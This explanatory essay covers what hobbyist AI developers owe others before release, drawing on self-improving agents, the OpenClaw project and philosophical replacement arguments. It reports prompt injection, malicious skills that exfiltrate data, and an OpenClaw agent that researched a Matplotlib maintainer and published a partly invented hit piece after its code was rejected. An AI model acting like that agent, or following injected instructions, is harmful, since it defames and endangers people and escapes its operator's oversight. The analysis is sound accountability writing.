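# What hobbyist and independent developers owe others before releasing powerful AI systems

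## What can one developer build, and what changes on release?

An independent AI developer is a person or small informal group that builds AI systems with no employer, institution or review board answerable for the work. A hobbyist is an independent developer who works unpaid. Since about 2023, one person with a laptop and a paid account at an AI company has been able to write a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, and to publish it for anyone to copy. Some of these programs revise parts of themselves. Companies and universities have lawyers, colleagues and sometimes an ethics committee who can object before a system is released, but a person working alone has to seek out objections. It is unclear whether they are obliged to, whom they would ask, or whether it matters if someone less careful is about to build the same thing.

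One programmer asked more or less these questions in public before the present tools existed. On 19 November 2020 a user called MrLight put them to LessWrong, a forum on reasoning whose members write a great deal about risks from AI. The archive at GreaterWrong (2020), an alternative site for reading the forum, lists the post as "Should I do it?", with 16 comments and a score of −3. The text itself opens with the line *Shall we bite the apple?*

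The poster, who mentions 34 years of programming and an abandoned mathematics degree, asks readers to imagine a small program that rewrites itself until it becomes an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle any kind of problem. In this scenario, each component has passed its tests separately, and the remaining steps are to translate them into a faster language, join them and run the program. The poster cannot guarantee that anyone could stop the process afterwards, finds a safe test environment too expensive, and has written to governments and businesses without getting an answer. The poster asks whether to run the program and see what happens, say nothing and watch somebody else have the idea, publish the method without the program, or find a funder, who would then partly control the result.

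One reply said that the design most likely did not work, and that if it did, the poster would lose control of it and human life would end a bit later. The practical advice was to run it only on a computer with no network connection and, at any sign of self-improvement, to show it to someone well versed in AI safety before connecting anything. The poster objected that no laptop or isolated machine had enough computing power, and added that universities and specialists were already in the conversation but none of them could settle the moral question. In other replies, MrLight considered renting capacity in the cloud, worried that a thief could turn the code into a worm, and wondered whether to stop worrying and "just try it out". By then MrLight was no longer treating the system as hypothetical and said it was "only a few months" from completion.

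The post contains no code or results, and parts that pass their tests separately often fail together, so "it probably does not work" was a good guess. The anonymous poster shared this ambition with John Carmack, the programmer best known for the game Doom, who had announced a year earlier that he would work on AGI. Carmack reasoned that the prize was enormous and that he had a "non-negligible chance of making a difference" (Willison, 2019). MrLight applied the same reasoning to a small probability of immense harm and was paralysed.

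Anyone can download a program that rewrites its own code and gets measurably better at a task, so "It probably does not work" would be a weaker answer today. These programs fall far short of what the poster imagined, and they depend on a component that no hobbyist built.

### The parts of an agent

That component is the model. A language model is a program that continues text, and what it learns in training is stored in numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. The model by itself only returns text, so to make it act, somebody writes a scaffold, which is code that gives the model tools, memory and a loop. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a description of the situation. The model returns text that names an action, such as a web search or a command, and the scaffold carries out the action, appends the result and prompts the model again.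 An agent is a model in a scaffold that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Its operator is whoever runs it, who may not be the person who wrote it.

A hobbyist usually builds the scaffold, which can be a few hundred lines of Python, and relies on a company for the model, because training a capable one takes a data centre. The company either rents the model out over the internet or publishes its weights. Published weights have become a realistic option for people at home. By November 2026, Willison was writing about experiments on his own laptop with Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion weights. A model of that size is less capable than the best rented ones, but no company can see what it does or switch it off.

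Hobbyist agents of this sort first appeared in the spring of 2023, within weeks of OpenAI releasing its GPT-4 model. Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, which took a goal in plain English, had the model write and criticise a plan, and then executed the commands the model returned. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, published BabyAGI, a short script that kept a to-do list and used separate requests to the model to carry out the top task, add new tasks based on the result, and reorder the list. Both drew huge attention on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Neither worked very well, and runs got stuck in loops or lost track of the task. One agent from those weeks wrote itself a plugin for web requests to get better at writing plugins, which alarmed some onlookers. All of this changed only the code around GPT-4, not the model's weights.

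### Three kinds of self-improvement

A self-improving agent changes its own instructions, scaffold or weights and keeps the changes that improve its score. The cost depends heavily on which of these it changes.

Editing an agent's instructions takes fewer resources than the other methods of self-improvement. After finishing or failing a task, the agent writes a note in a file, such as "this site needs a login" or "run the tests before answering." The scaffold loads the file at the start of the next session, so the same model works from different instructions. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that one programmer first released in late 2025, keeps its memory in such files. The operator can read and delete the notes. An agent that writes notes without checking whether they help is not, strictly speaking, self-improving. It may be getting worse, since a wrong note stays in effect until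 somebody notices. The agent becomes self-improving once it tries the same tasks under the old and new instructions and keeps the better set.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the standard example of rewriting the scaffold. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic system, so Zhang and colleagues used a test instead. They began with a deliberately simple coding agent, which consisted of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with frozen weights, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each round then went as follows.

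1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scorers have better odds, and so do agents with few offspring.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own test performance, proposes one new feature and writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code at all, and another 140 if it looks like one of the best two so far.
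4. If it runs and can still edit code it joins the archive, even when it scores worse than its parent.

Keeping the weaker versions mattered because the line that led to the best agent dipped in performance at rounds 4 and 56, where a system that always built on its latest version could have got stuck.

After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of bug-fixing tasks from real software projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%, and the score on Polyglot, which consists of exercises in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were mundane. The agent learned to view specific lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts and have a model choose among them. When an unchanging agent did all the rewriting, the gains tapered off early, which is the best evidence that having the agent rewrite itself helped.

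On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, as one would expect after picking the highest of many noisy scores. SWE-bench Verified scores are also unreliable. Zhang and colleagues already thought it likely that its tasks were in models' training data. *SWE-ABS* (2026) then used language models to write harder tests for 251 of the 500 tasks, at a cost of about $1,250, and found that success rates had been inflated. The before-and-after comparison is still reasonably sound because both agents faced the same tests, but 50% is a poor estimate of how many bugs the agent really fixes. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a self-improving loop selects for whatever scores well, so anything the test doesn't check, including safety, can get worse from one generation to the next.

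The Darwin Gödel Machine now has several successors. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools for itself during a task, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine changes only between generations. Zhang and colleagues also kept the agent from changing the procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two systems that can change how they modify themselves: Gödel Agent, which came out before the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the more recent Hyperagents. Some groups have moved to newer tests. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) uses 60 tasks from each of SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, though ChatGPT picked them.

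A determined individual can now afford to run a self-improving coding agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's original run on SWE-bench took two weeks and about $22,000 in model fees. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) puts a full run of either its own method or the Darwin Gödel Machine at about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot, with most of the money spent on testing. Testing one agent on 60 Polyglot tasks costs $60 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $20 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. At the Haiku price, a hobbyist could test twenty versions for about $400, plus the cost of writing them.

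Running the model at home removes even that bill. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), Liu and colleagues reached 78.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model has 35 billion weights, which take up about 18 gigabytes at four bits each and fit in the memory of a good gaming computer. Each task is worth 1.7 points, and the model is much newer than the one Zhang and colleagues used, so the whole difference between the two results should not be credited to better self-improvement. Still, the result suggests that the loop no longer needs a large company's model.

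Retraining an agent's weights is more expensive. The agent would attempt a task repeatedly, train on its successful attempts and then run on the new weights. Zhang and colleagues envisaged an agent that rewrites its own training script, but left that for future work because of the computing cost. One person with a single graphics processor (GPU) can fine-tune a small published model, which means training it a little further on new examples. One person still can't train a model close to the best ones from scratch.

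Autoresearch, the best-known example that runs on one person's hardware, is close to this kind of self-improvement but not quite an instance of it. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in March 2026. In it, an agent edits the code that trains a small language model on a single GPU, and people with weaker machines can shrink the model further. Fortune (2026) describes the design as one agent improving one piece of code along a single path. *Karpathy's Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026) reports that in the related project nanochat, agents made 110 changes to the code in 12 hours and reduced the model's error on held-out text without slowing training. Nanochat can train a model at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in about two hours on eight high-end GPUs, which costs tens of dollars at ordinary rental prices.

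Bansal's subtitle, "AI That Improves Its Own Training", overstates the result. The agent improves the training of a different and far weaker model, and its own weights don't change. For the process to be self-improving, the trained model would have to be good enough to do the editing, and a GPT-2 is far from that. An individual in 2026 can therefore afford an agent that edits its notes and, with some saving, one that rewrites its scaffold, but can retrain weights only at small scale.

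### What release changes

One person can do all of this alone on their own machine. A developer who runs a system privately sees what it does and can shut it down. A private system can still cause harm, because an agent with network access can send messages or spend money before it is released. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept their agents in sandboxes, which are isolated environments, with time limits and little network access, and recorded every change so that they could undo it.

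When a developer offers the system as a service, strangers can send requests to a copy the developer hosts. Some will try things the developer never thought of. But the developer can still block a user, fix a fault for everyone at once, or shut the service down.

Open release means publishing the code or the weights for anyone to copy. The developer cannot reliably undo it, because deleting the original page does not delete the copies. Autoresearch already has a list of forks, which are versions that other programmers have adapted and published. Those would remain even if Karpathy withdrew his.

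Release also makes safeguards optional. Zhang and colleagues planned to publish their code with sandboxing on by default, with guardrails and documentation, and without any components that grant elevated access to a computer. They also discourage running the agents outside a sandbox. These measures are sensible precautions against accidents, but they do little to stop someone who finds the sandbox inconvenient, because anyone with the code can delete the line that starts it. Learned refusals in a model with published weights are only slightly harder to remove, since a modest amount of further training can do it.

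After release, whoever runs a copy chooses its goal, and the developer no longer knows who the operators are or what they want. MrLight's imagined program accepted any goal that someone could define formally, which is why the poster feared theft. Karpathy presents the same generality as an attraction, saying in remarks quoted by Fortune that a swarm of agents could work on any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate.

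When a scaffold calls a rented model, the company behind the model can still refuse requests or close an account. How much this limits misuse depends on how easily an operator can switch models, which Zhang and colleagues tested. They took the agent that had evolved around Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran it with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 200 tasks, the original plain scaffold scored 19.0% with the new model and the evolved one scored 59.5%, higher than anything in the original run. With OpenAI's o3-mini the gain was smaller, from 23.0% to 33.0%. This is a problem for developers who test a scaffold carefully before publishing it, because a year later operators will be running it with a better model than the one tested.

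A developer can try to keep some control for longer through a staged release, first giving access to a few people or to a weaker version, then widening it as evidence comes in. The final stage is still as irreversible as an immediate open release.

Before release, a developer can also consult others and disclose information about the system, two steps that are easily confused. Consultation means asking an outside party for a judgement before deciding, without necessarily having to follow it. Disclosure means telling others, privately or publicly, that a system exists, what it can do or how it works. A developer can publish a full technical description on launch day without having consulted anyone. Disclosure can also come close to release. Publishing the method without the program, as MrLight considered, would have left most readers in 2020 with months of work, but a coding agent can now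 turn a sufficiently exact description into working code much faster.

In *Shall we bite the apple?*, the poster argues that the method should be published if it is a dead end, so that somebody can show why, and withheld if it works, because some curious reader will run it. Each half is reasonable, but the poster did not know which applied, and publishing to find out does harm if the method works. Showing the design in confidence to one competent person could expose a flaw at far less risk, and the commenters recommended roughly that. But this requires someone willing to look. The governments and businesses the poster had contacted had not replied, and the specialists who did talk had not resolved the moral question.

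## What does a developer owe to the people a system may affect?

What an independent developer owes others depends mostly on when one person may expose another to danger, a question older than AI. Developers can take large risks with their own computers, savings and data. But an agent with an email account or a web browser also affects people who never installed it or agreed to the risk.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that people have a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk by others, and that an exposure is acceptable only when it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. The right needs a limit because a right against every risk would forbid driving to work. Driving roughly meets Hansson's condition, because pedestrians also rely on ambulances and deliveries, and drivers need a licence and insurance. AI agents are harder to justify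 this way. Volunteers who maintain free software benefit when strangers can send them code, but it is doubtful that they benefit when strangers' unattended agents can.

Even where a risk is acceptable, the developer should take care to prevent harm they can foresee. How much care depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how much effort or money it would take to prevent. Hobbyists can easily underestimate the likelihood because they judge it from their own machine. A fault that affects one user in 10,000 will probably never appear there, but it will affect about ten users in 100,000. A developer can foresee harm without intending it, and can no longer call a fault unforeseeable once someone has reported it.

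Users also need to know the risks of using a system. A clear warning lets them decide whether to accept those risks, and anyone who does so takes on part of the responsibility. But a warning works only if users can understand it, and it does nothing for third parties, who will never see the installation page.

If a fault appears after release, the developer should do what they can to fix it, tell users to update and help anyone it harmed. Old copies of openly released code keep running even after a fix, so a developer who plans an open release has to do more to prevent harm beforehand.

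Most hobby projects need almost none of this. A script that renames holiday photos, for example, can do little harm to strangers. A developer's duties grow with what the system can do to people and with the number of copies running.

### Does being an amateur lower the standard?

A hobbyist who is unpaid, untrained and working alone still owes the people a system may affect what a company would owe them. David Hahn, a teenager in Michigan, was all three in 1994 when he tried to build a nuclear reactor in a garden shed. He collected radioactive material from smoke detectors and lantern mantles, and wrote to experts for advice while posing as a physics teacher. The US Environmental Protection Agency cleared the site the following year. The radiation was as dangerous to his neighbours as it would have been if a paid engineer had produced it. Hahn's age and ignorance are reasons to blame him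 less, but they don't change what he owed his neighbours.

If anything, his lack of training gave him more reason to stop. An expert can sometimes tell that an unusual step is safe, but a beginner who can't tell has to allow that it may not be. English courts similarly hold learner drivers to the standard of a competent driver.

A developer who works unpaid owes users less. Someone who gives software away doesn't owe them support forever and can fairly tell them to take it or leave it, but third parties never had that choice. Being small matters too, because a hobbyist can't pay for months of testing. But a hobbyist can hold back a release or leave out a risky feature without spending any money.

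The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, last revised its Code of Ethics in 2018. Under the Code, computing professionals should avoid harm, and those who cause it unintentionally should undo or reduce it as far as possible. They should work only in areas where they are competent and evaluate the risks of their systems thoroughly, taking extraordinary care with machine learning. They should frequently reassess a system as it evolves in use, or not deploy it, if its future risks can't be reliably predicted. This last requirement is hard to meet after an open release, because the developer often can't see how the system is used.

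According to its preamble, the ACM Code is meant for everyone in computing, including students, aspiring practitioners and anyone who uses computing in an impactful way. That covers a hobbyist who publishes an agent. But ACM enforces the Code through membership, so it is only advice for a hobbyist who never joined.

In *Ethics of AI-based invention* (2023), Andy Matuschak tried to decide what he owed to others as an independent inventor. He designs experimental software, funded by online supporters, and wanted to build a reading tool that used a language model, which is among the most harmless uses of AI. One acquaintance told him that he was "just not that important" and that any effect he had on the pace of AI would be imperceptible.

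Matuschak thought this was basically right about his direct effects. But younger designers look up to him, startups copy his work without adopting his ethics, and the copies attract investors. He therefore committed to publishing AI-based work only if he thought it likely to have significant social benefit, and to avoiding hype when he published it. He also ruled out systems that others could directly turn into weapons, that could cause disastrous accidents, or that were likely to displace jobs directly. He accepts that this means staying away from self-driving cars for now, despite the number of people who die on the roads. He worries very little about software made only for three friends to use.

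He also promised to set up a way for the public to participate before deploying anything, and to withdraw the system if the public decided he should. He could keep this promise for a service he hosts, but he could not withdraw code that others had copied. Matuschak himself says that learning by experiment is a poor guide when a decision has large, irreversible consequences.

He presents all this as a personal inquiry and asks other technologists only to think hard about the problem. Some of his limits go further than most people would accept as a duty. A ban on displacing jobs would rule out a lot of ordinary software, and he admits that the general rule behind it is impossible to evaluate. His point about influence is more widely useful because it ties the amount of care to how far the work spreads, which can be a long way even for one person's work.

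### How one project's volunteers saw misuse

Matuschak was deliberating before he had released anything. For their 2022 study, *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues spoke to developers of a project that makes tools for deepfakes, videos in which one person's likeness replaces another's. The project's software was already public, and its developers knew that others misused it. The study cites a 2019 survey in which 96% of online deepfakes were non-consensual pornography. An anonymous Reddit user had posted the original face-swapping code, and the project's first leader copied it to GitHub. Later leaders rewrote it and released it under the GNU General Public License (GPL). Anyone may use and change GPL code for any purpose, but must publish any version they distribute on the same terms.

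They completed eleven interviews with people who wrote the code, moderated the forums, helped users or used the software themselves. All were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, with a median of seven years' programming experience and two years with AI. Most interviews were video calls of about an hour, and two were text chats. They wanted to find out how members reasoned about the ethics of their work. Among other things, they asked whether anyone had considered giving up the open-source licence, and how a leader would feel if somebody used the project for something he disagreed with.

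Many participants appealed to Freedom 0, the free-software movement's term for the freedom to run a program for any purpose. One leader said the project had "very limited control" because free software comes without restrictions. A moderator thought closing the source would kill the project, which depended on free help and ideas.

Others regarded the software as a neutral tool. One compared the developers to people who make paint and canvas, and several mentioned Photoshop, whose makers nobody blames for a faked picture. Participants also thought deepfakes were inevitable whether or not they took part.

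The leaders had discussed a pornography filter and a watermark to mark videos as fake. Many participants saw no point in these safeguards, since anyone could remove them from open-source code. One leader feared they would backfire by driving users to an altered copy of the software, with a new community that had no moderators or ethical guidelines.

Some went further and argued that more deepfakes would do good by teaching people to distrust video. Others were reassured that convincing fakes were hard to make, even though the project's goal was to make fakes easier to produce and more realistic.

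Despite these views, the developers published a statement against unethical uses, banned discussion of pornography on their forums, and refused technical help to people who wanted to make it. The software was difficult to set up, so refusing help made abuse harder, but people could still get help by keeping quiet about their bad intentions. One leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports. He tried not to read those details and used the reports to improve the software.

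The project's leaders acted partly out of concern for its reputation. Google had removed the project from its search results, GitHub had put it behind a login page, and Discord had banned some of its members. One leader said the public statements were a response to this, and he adopted a code of conduct because GitHub required it before lifting the login requirement. So outside pressure on a volunteer project can work, although the leaders complained that a rival project linked directly to a pornography site and apparently faced no such restrictions.

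Widder and colleagues interviewed only eleven people, all from one project, which they chose because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics. Its leaders also helped write the recruitment message. The interviewees' accounts of their conduct may differ from what they did. Widder and colleagues conclude that the efforts against misuse were "having clear effects", but their evidence is that users believed the developers were doing all they could. They did not measure whether misuse fell or interview the women in the videos. The study is good evidence of how open-source developers justify themselves, but it provides little evidence about whether refusing support protects anyone.

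### Free use and neutral tools

Developers who appeal to Freedom 0 treat the result of a licensing decision as if it were unavoidable. Widder and colleagues point out that the leader who regretted his lack of control had helped choose the licence. By the time of the interviews, that choice was effectively irreversible, because changing the licence would have required the consent of many anonymous contributors. This explains why the developers were stuck with the licence, but it doesn't show that choosing it was a good decision.

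The GPL also restricts developers less than the participants thought. It lets other people remove a filter, but it doesn't stop the developers from including one in their own version. And a licence is an arrangement between developers and users. The woman whose face appears in a video is not a party to it, so it cannot waive any claim she has.

Free-software advocates have a serious reason for their rule. A large program can contain code from hundreds of authors, and if each banned the uses they disliked, nobody could be sure which uses were still allowed. This is an objection to the licences that the Ethical Source movement designs to restrict harmful uses, but not to filters, cautious default settings or refusing to help.

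The comparison with paint is fair for general-purpose software. The author of a library for multiplying matrices can't anticipate most of its uses, and bears little responsibility if somebody uses it in a deepfake. The comparison is less convincing for a narrow tool whose makers already know that people abuse it. Widder and colleagues add, following the philosopher Bruno Latour, that a tool's design makes some uses easier than others. Their participants implicitly agreed whenever they took comfort in how hard the software was to use. If difficulty protects people, the developers remove some of that protection each time they make the tool easier to use.

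The same reasoning answers much of the worry about removable safeguards, because the fact that someone can remove a safeguard is not a good reason to assume that everyone will. One participant observed that people who want to make abusive pornography usually aren't interested in how the software works. He thought a filter would stop a lot of them and that only very good programmers would get round it. The leader's fear of driving users to an unmoderated copy might still be right, and Widder and colleagues recommend studying how well such restrictions last.

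Widder and colleagues also separate harms of implementation, which better code can fix, from harms of use, which happen when the software works as intended. Open source is good at addressing harms of implementation, because outsiders can read the code and find the mistakes. It is much worse at addressing harms of use, because nobody can see what people are doing with the software.

### OpenClaw

An agent is harder to describe as a neutral tool, because it can take actions that its operator never chose. The best-known case is OpenClaw, which the programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 under an earlier name. He built the first version in a weekend, according to Aikido's *Why trying to secure OpenClaw is ridiculous*. OpenClaw connects a language model to messaging apps and lets it use the owner's files, email, calendar, browser and command line. By early February, it had more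 than 145,000 GitHub stars, which are similar to bookmarks, according to Sergey (2026) in *OpenClaw security 101*. A month later it had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks.

Security researchers soon found serious faults. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* describes how a hacker got in through a backdoor in a shop attached to the project. OpenClaw users can install skills, which are add-ons that tell the agent how to do a task, and Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched* describes a catalogue where uploads were not moderated. Cisco's researchers tested one third-party skill and found that it sent data out without the user's knowledge. Aikido mentions hundreds of malicious skills and tens of thousands of exposed installations that leaked credentials. Aikido and Kaspersky sell security products, so they have an interest in alarming people, but the faults were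 real enough that the project spent months fixing them.

Agents like this are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or document and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. Language models have no reliable way to distinguish instructions they should follow from other text, so programmers can't fix this as they would an ordinary bug.

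Steinberger's early response was mixed. He warned users against cheap or local models, which he called "very gullible", and hired a security researcher who had reported a fault and submitted a fix with the report. But when people without technical knowledge began installing the software, he said "the cat's out of the bag", according to flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw Creator Makes Strong Case Against OpenClaw*. That post is hostile to him and may present his remarks unfavorably. One of the project's maintainers warned users more bluntly that OpenClaw was "far too dangerous" for anyone who couldn't understand how to run a command line.

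In February 2026 Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. The security firm Trail of Bits later audited the code under an OpenAI programme. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical, and says the project fixed all those it could act on. One lesson from the audit was that withdrawing an agent's permission should also stop tasks already under way. Version 2.0, released at the end of August, still left the sandbox for untrusted code off by default.

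Blaming Steinberger for not preparing a weekend project for hundreds of thousands of users would be harsh, since few such projects find more than a handful. By the end of January, however, he knew how many people were installing it and what could go wrong. "The cat's out of the bag" was true of the copies already in circulation, but he could still change the defaults for everyone who installed the next version. The audit was a proper repair, and open code made it easier for outsiders to find the faults. But the audit came about ten months after the first release, when he had the backing of a large company, which most hobbyists can't count on.

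### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

A good audit would not have prevented the harm that OpenClaw became known for in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. A GitHub account in the name of MJ Rathbun submitted a minor performance improvement to the library. Willison (2026) noted that the account was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue", a label meant for newcomers. Matplotlib requires a human who can show they understand any new code, so Shambaugh closed the pull request.

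The agent then researched Shambaugh and published an attack of about 1,100 words on its own blog. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh describes how the agent went through his contribution record and personal information, invented some details, and attributed his decision to prejudice and fear of competition. It later posted an apology, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*, but left the attack online. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of online commenters took the agent's side, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*.

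The agent ran on OpenClaw. Its operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack, and Shambaugh published the operator's account in a later post on The Shamblog. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that none of the companies could see everything it was doing. The operator supervised it mostly through messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and afterwards told the agent to act more professionally.

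OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file called SOUL.md. This one described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down and to champion free speech, but also not to be an asshole. It contained no instructions to harass anyone and no sign of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's refusals.

OpenClaw's standard version of the file includes the line "This file is yours to evolve", so the agent could have written parts of its own personality. The operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared. Shambaugh thought that most likely the operator had written several of the lines and the agent had added or changed others.

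Nobody has independently confirmed how the attack came about. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published it without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence, published on The Shamblog, is a record of 59 hours of continuous activity, with the attack eight hours in. This makes a human impostor unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against an order from the operator, who could have sent a message at any point. The operator also could not be identified and had reason to play down their own part.

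### Dividing the responsibility

Blaming one person more for such an incident doesn't mean blaming the others less. The operator bears the most responsibility on either account. According to the security company Orange Cyberdefense, the person deploying an agent still controls, among other things, its goal, tools, credentials and running time, and which actions need approval. This operator told the agent to keep a blog and to answer people without asking first, lost track of what its personality file said, and left it running for six days after the attack. The operator protected their own private data with the virtual machine but took no comparable precaution for the maintainers the agent was approaching.

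Steinberger's share of the responsibility is smaller. He didn't know this operator and couldn't have predicted an attack on a particular volunteer. But he published a scaffold that let an agent act in public and rewrite its own personality, and he could have foreseen that some operators would hardly watch it. The scaffold could, by default, hold public posts until the operator approves them. Operators could remove that check, as they could remove a deepfake filter, but one who tells the agent "you respond, dont ask me" may never change the default.

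The model companies are the hardest to judge because the operator did not say which models the agent was using when it wrote the attack. Shambaugh believes that ChatGPT or Claude would have refused to write it. But OpenClaw can run on models from the same companies, and a model given only part of the context may not recognize a request for an angry blog post about a software dispute as harassment. When a company rents out access to the model, its records may be the only link between an agent and a person.

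Shambaugh had to appeal on his blog for the agent's owner to come forward. He wants rules that make agents traceable to their operators, with liability for the harm agents cause. Participants at a workshop described in IST's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* also warned of a "traceability crisis". A scaffold author can't solve this alone, but can make the agent identify itself as an agent and give a way to contact its operator.

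Scaffold authors can no longer treat an incident like this as unforeseeable. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes a later case in which an agent wrote several blog posts complaining about the volunteer editors who had banned it.

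## Does it excuse the builder that someone else would have built it?

The deepfake developers whom Widder and colleagues interviewed thought that deepfakes were coming with or without them. The replacement argument uses this belief to excuse building something harmful, on the grounds that someone else would have built it anyway. Governments defend arms sales in the same way. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, who said as British prime minister in 2002 that if Britain closed its defence industry, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, went further in 2016. According to *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019), he told members of parliament that if Britain stopped selling weapons to Saudi Arabia, other Western countries would happily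 take over and would care less about humanitarian law. Johnson was making the careful-builder argument, which is that one ought to do the thing because whoever did it instead would take less care.

Predictions like these are convenient for the people who make them, and some are false. But suppose it is true that if a hobbyist had not published a dangerous agent on Monday, a stranger would have published an equivalent one on Tuesday. The hobbyist may still have done something wrong.

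### The steps of the argument

Written out in full, the replacement argument runs as follows.

1. If I don't build this system, someone else will build an equivalent one.
2. Theirs will do at least as much harm as mine.
3. So the outcome is no worse if I build it.
4. An act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse than it would otherwise have been.
5. So I am permitted to build it.
6. Nobody deserves blame for doing what they are permitted to do.
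7. So I am not to blame.

People tend to confuse the claims that the outcome is no worse, that the act is permitted and that the builder is blameless. The predictions in lines 1 and 2 support only the claim about the outcome. To conclude that the act is permitted, the builder also needs line 4. This is roughly what consequentialists believe, since they judge acts by their outcomes, but many other people reject it. The builder also has to defend line 6 separately.

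Andrew Fastow was the finance chief of Enron, an American energy company that hid huge losses before it collapsed in 2001, and he went to prison for his part in hiding them. In an interview that Falk and colleagues quote, he said that if he had refused, the company would have found another finance chief, "but that doesn't excuse it". Butterflies and Wheels gives a cruder example. A young man has decided that he and his friends will rob an old man, and nobody can talk him out of it. It would be absurd to say that one of the friends could therefore commit the robbery and be blameless. Consequentialists can use the replacement argument, because they compare an act with what would have happened otherwise, and this comparison is what makes the argument tempting. The essay wrongly claims that they can't, on the grounds that they regard any act with bad consequences as wrong.

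Line 3 also covers only the total amount of harm, not who suffers it. Another operator's agent might well have attacked a different volunteer instead of Scott Shambaugh. The total harm would have been the same, but Shambaugh would have been spared, and he still has a complaint even if a stranger would have suffered in his place. If people have a right not to be exposed to risk, as Hansson proposed, each person has that right individually. The replacement argument is more plausible when the same people would have suffered the same harm either way.

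### Glover's bandits and the weapons scientist

The standard discussion of the argument is "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", a 1975 essay by the British philosopher Jonathan Glover (translated into Polish in Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that if this is a good excuse, it is hard to think of a wrong it wouldn't excuse, because someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer. He still thinks the argument is very hard to refute, especially for people who, like him, judge acts by their consequences.

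Glover separates the claim that my act makes no difference from the claim that it makes too small a difference to matter. His best-known example concerns the second claim. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. The next week, the bandits have moral doubts about doing it again, but they notice that every plate holds 100 beans and that nobody can taste the difference one bean makes. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate. All the beans are gone, as before, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", as quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013).

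Each bandit has eaten 100 beans, which is one lunch. Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice should count as a fraction of the noticeable harm rather than as zero, which he calls the principle of divisibility. If a hundred acts like mine together do noticeable harm, I have done a hundredth of it. The principle applies where harm comes in degrees, as when people run electric heaters during a power shortage and each heater prolongs everybody's blackout by a hundredth of a second. It doesn't apply to an election, where a candidate who needs 1,000 votes gains nothing from the 950th.

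The bean example is a good reply to Matuschak's acquaintance, who told him that his effect on the pace of AI was imperceptible, but it doesn't answer the replacement argument. A bandit who stays at home saves each villager a bean only if no other bandit takes his place.

People often answer the weapons scientist by asking what would happen if everyone did that. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, thinks this question doesn't settle the matter, because the answer depends on how we describe "that". If every biologist worked on weapons, the result would be dreadful. But the scientist is taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, and if every biologist in that position did the same, there would be no more weapons research than before.

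Glover sees more promise in answering the scientist by pointing to side effects. A scientist who turns down the job can look for more useful work. Refusing on principle also makes weapons research a little less respectable among colleagues, and leaves the scientist free to campaign against it without seeming hypocritical. Some side effects reinforce themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. A small party that loses votes looks less likely to win, and so loses more. A well-known developer who releases a dangerous tool and calls it inevitable could start a similar spiral by making the next release easier to excuse.

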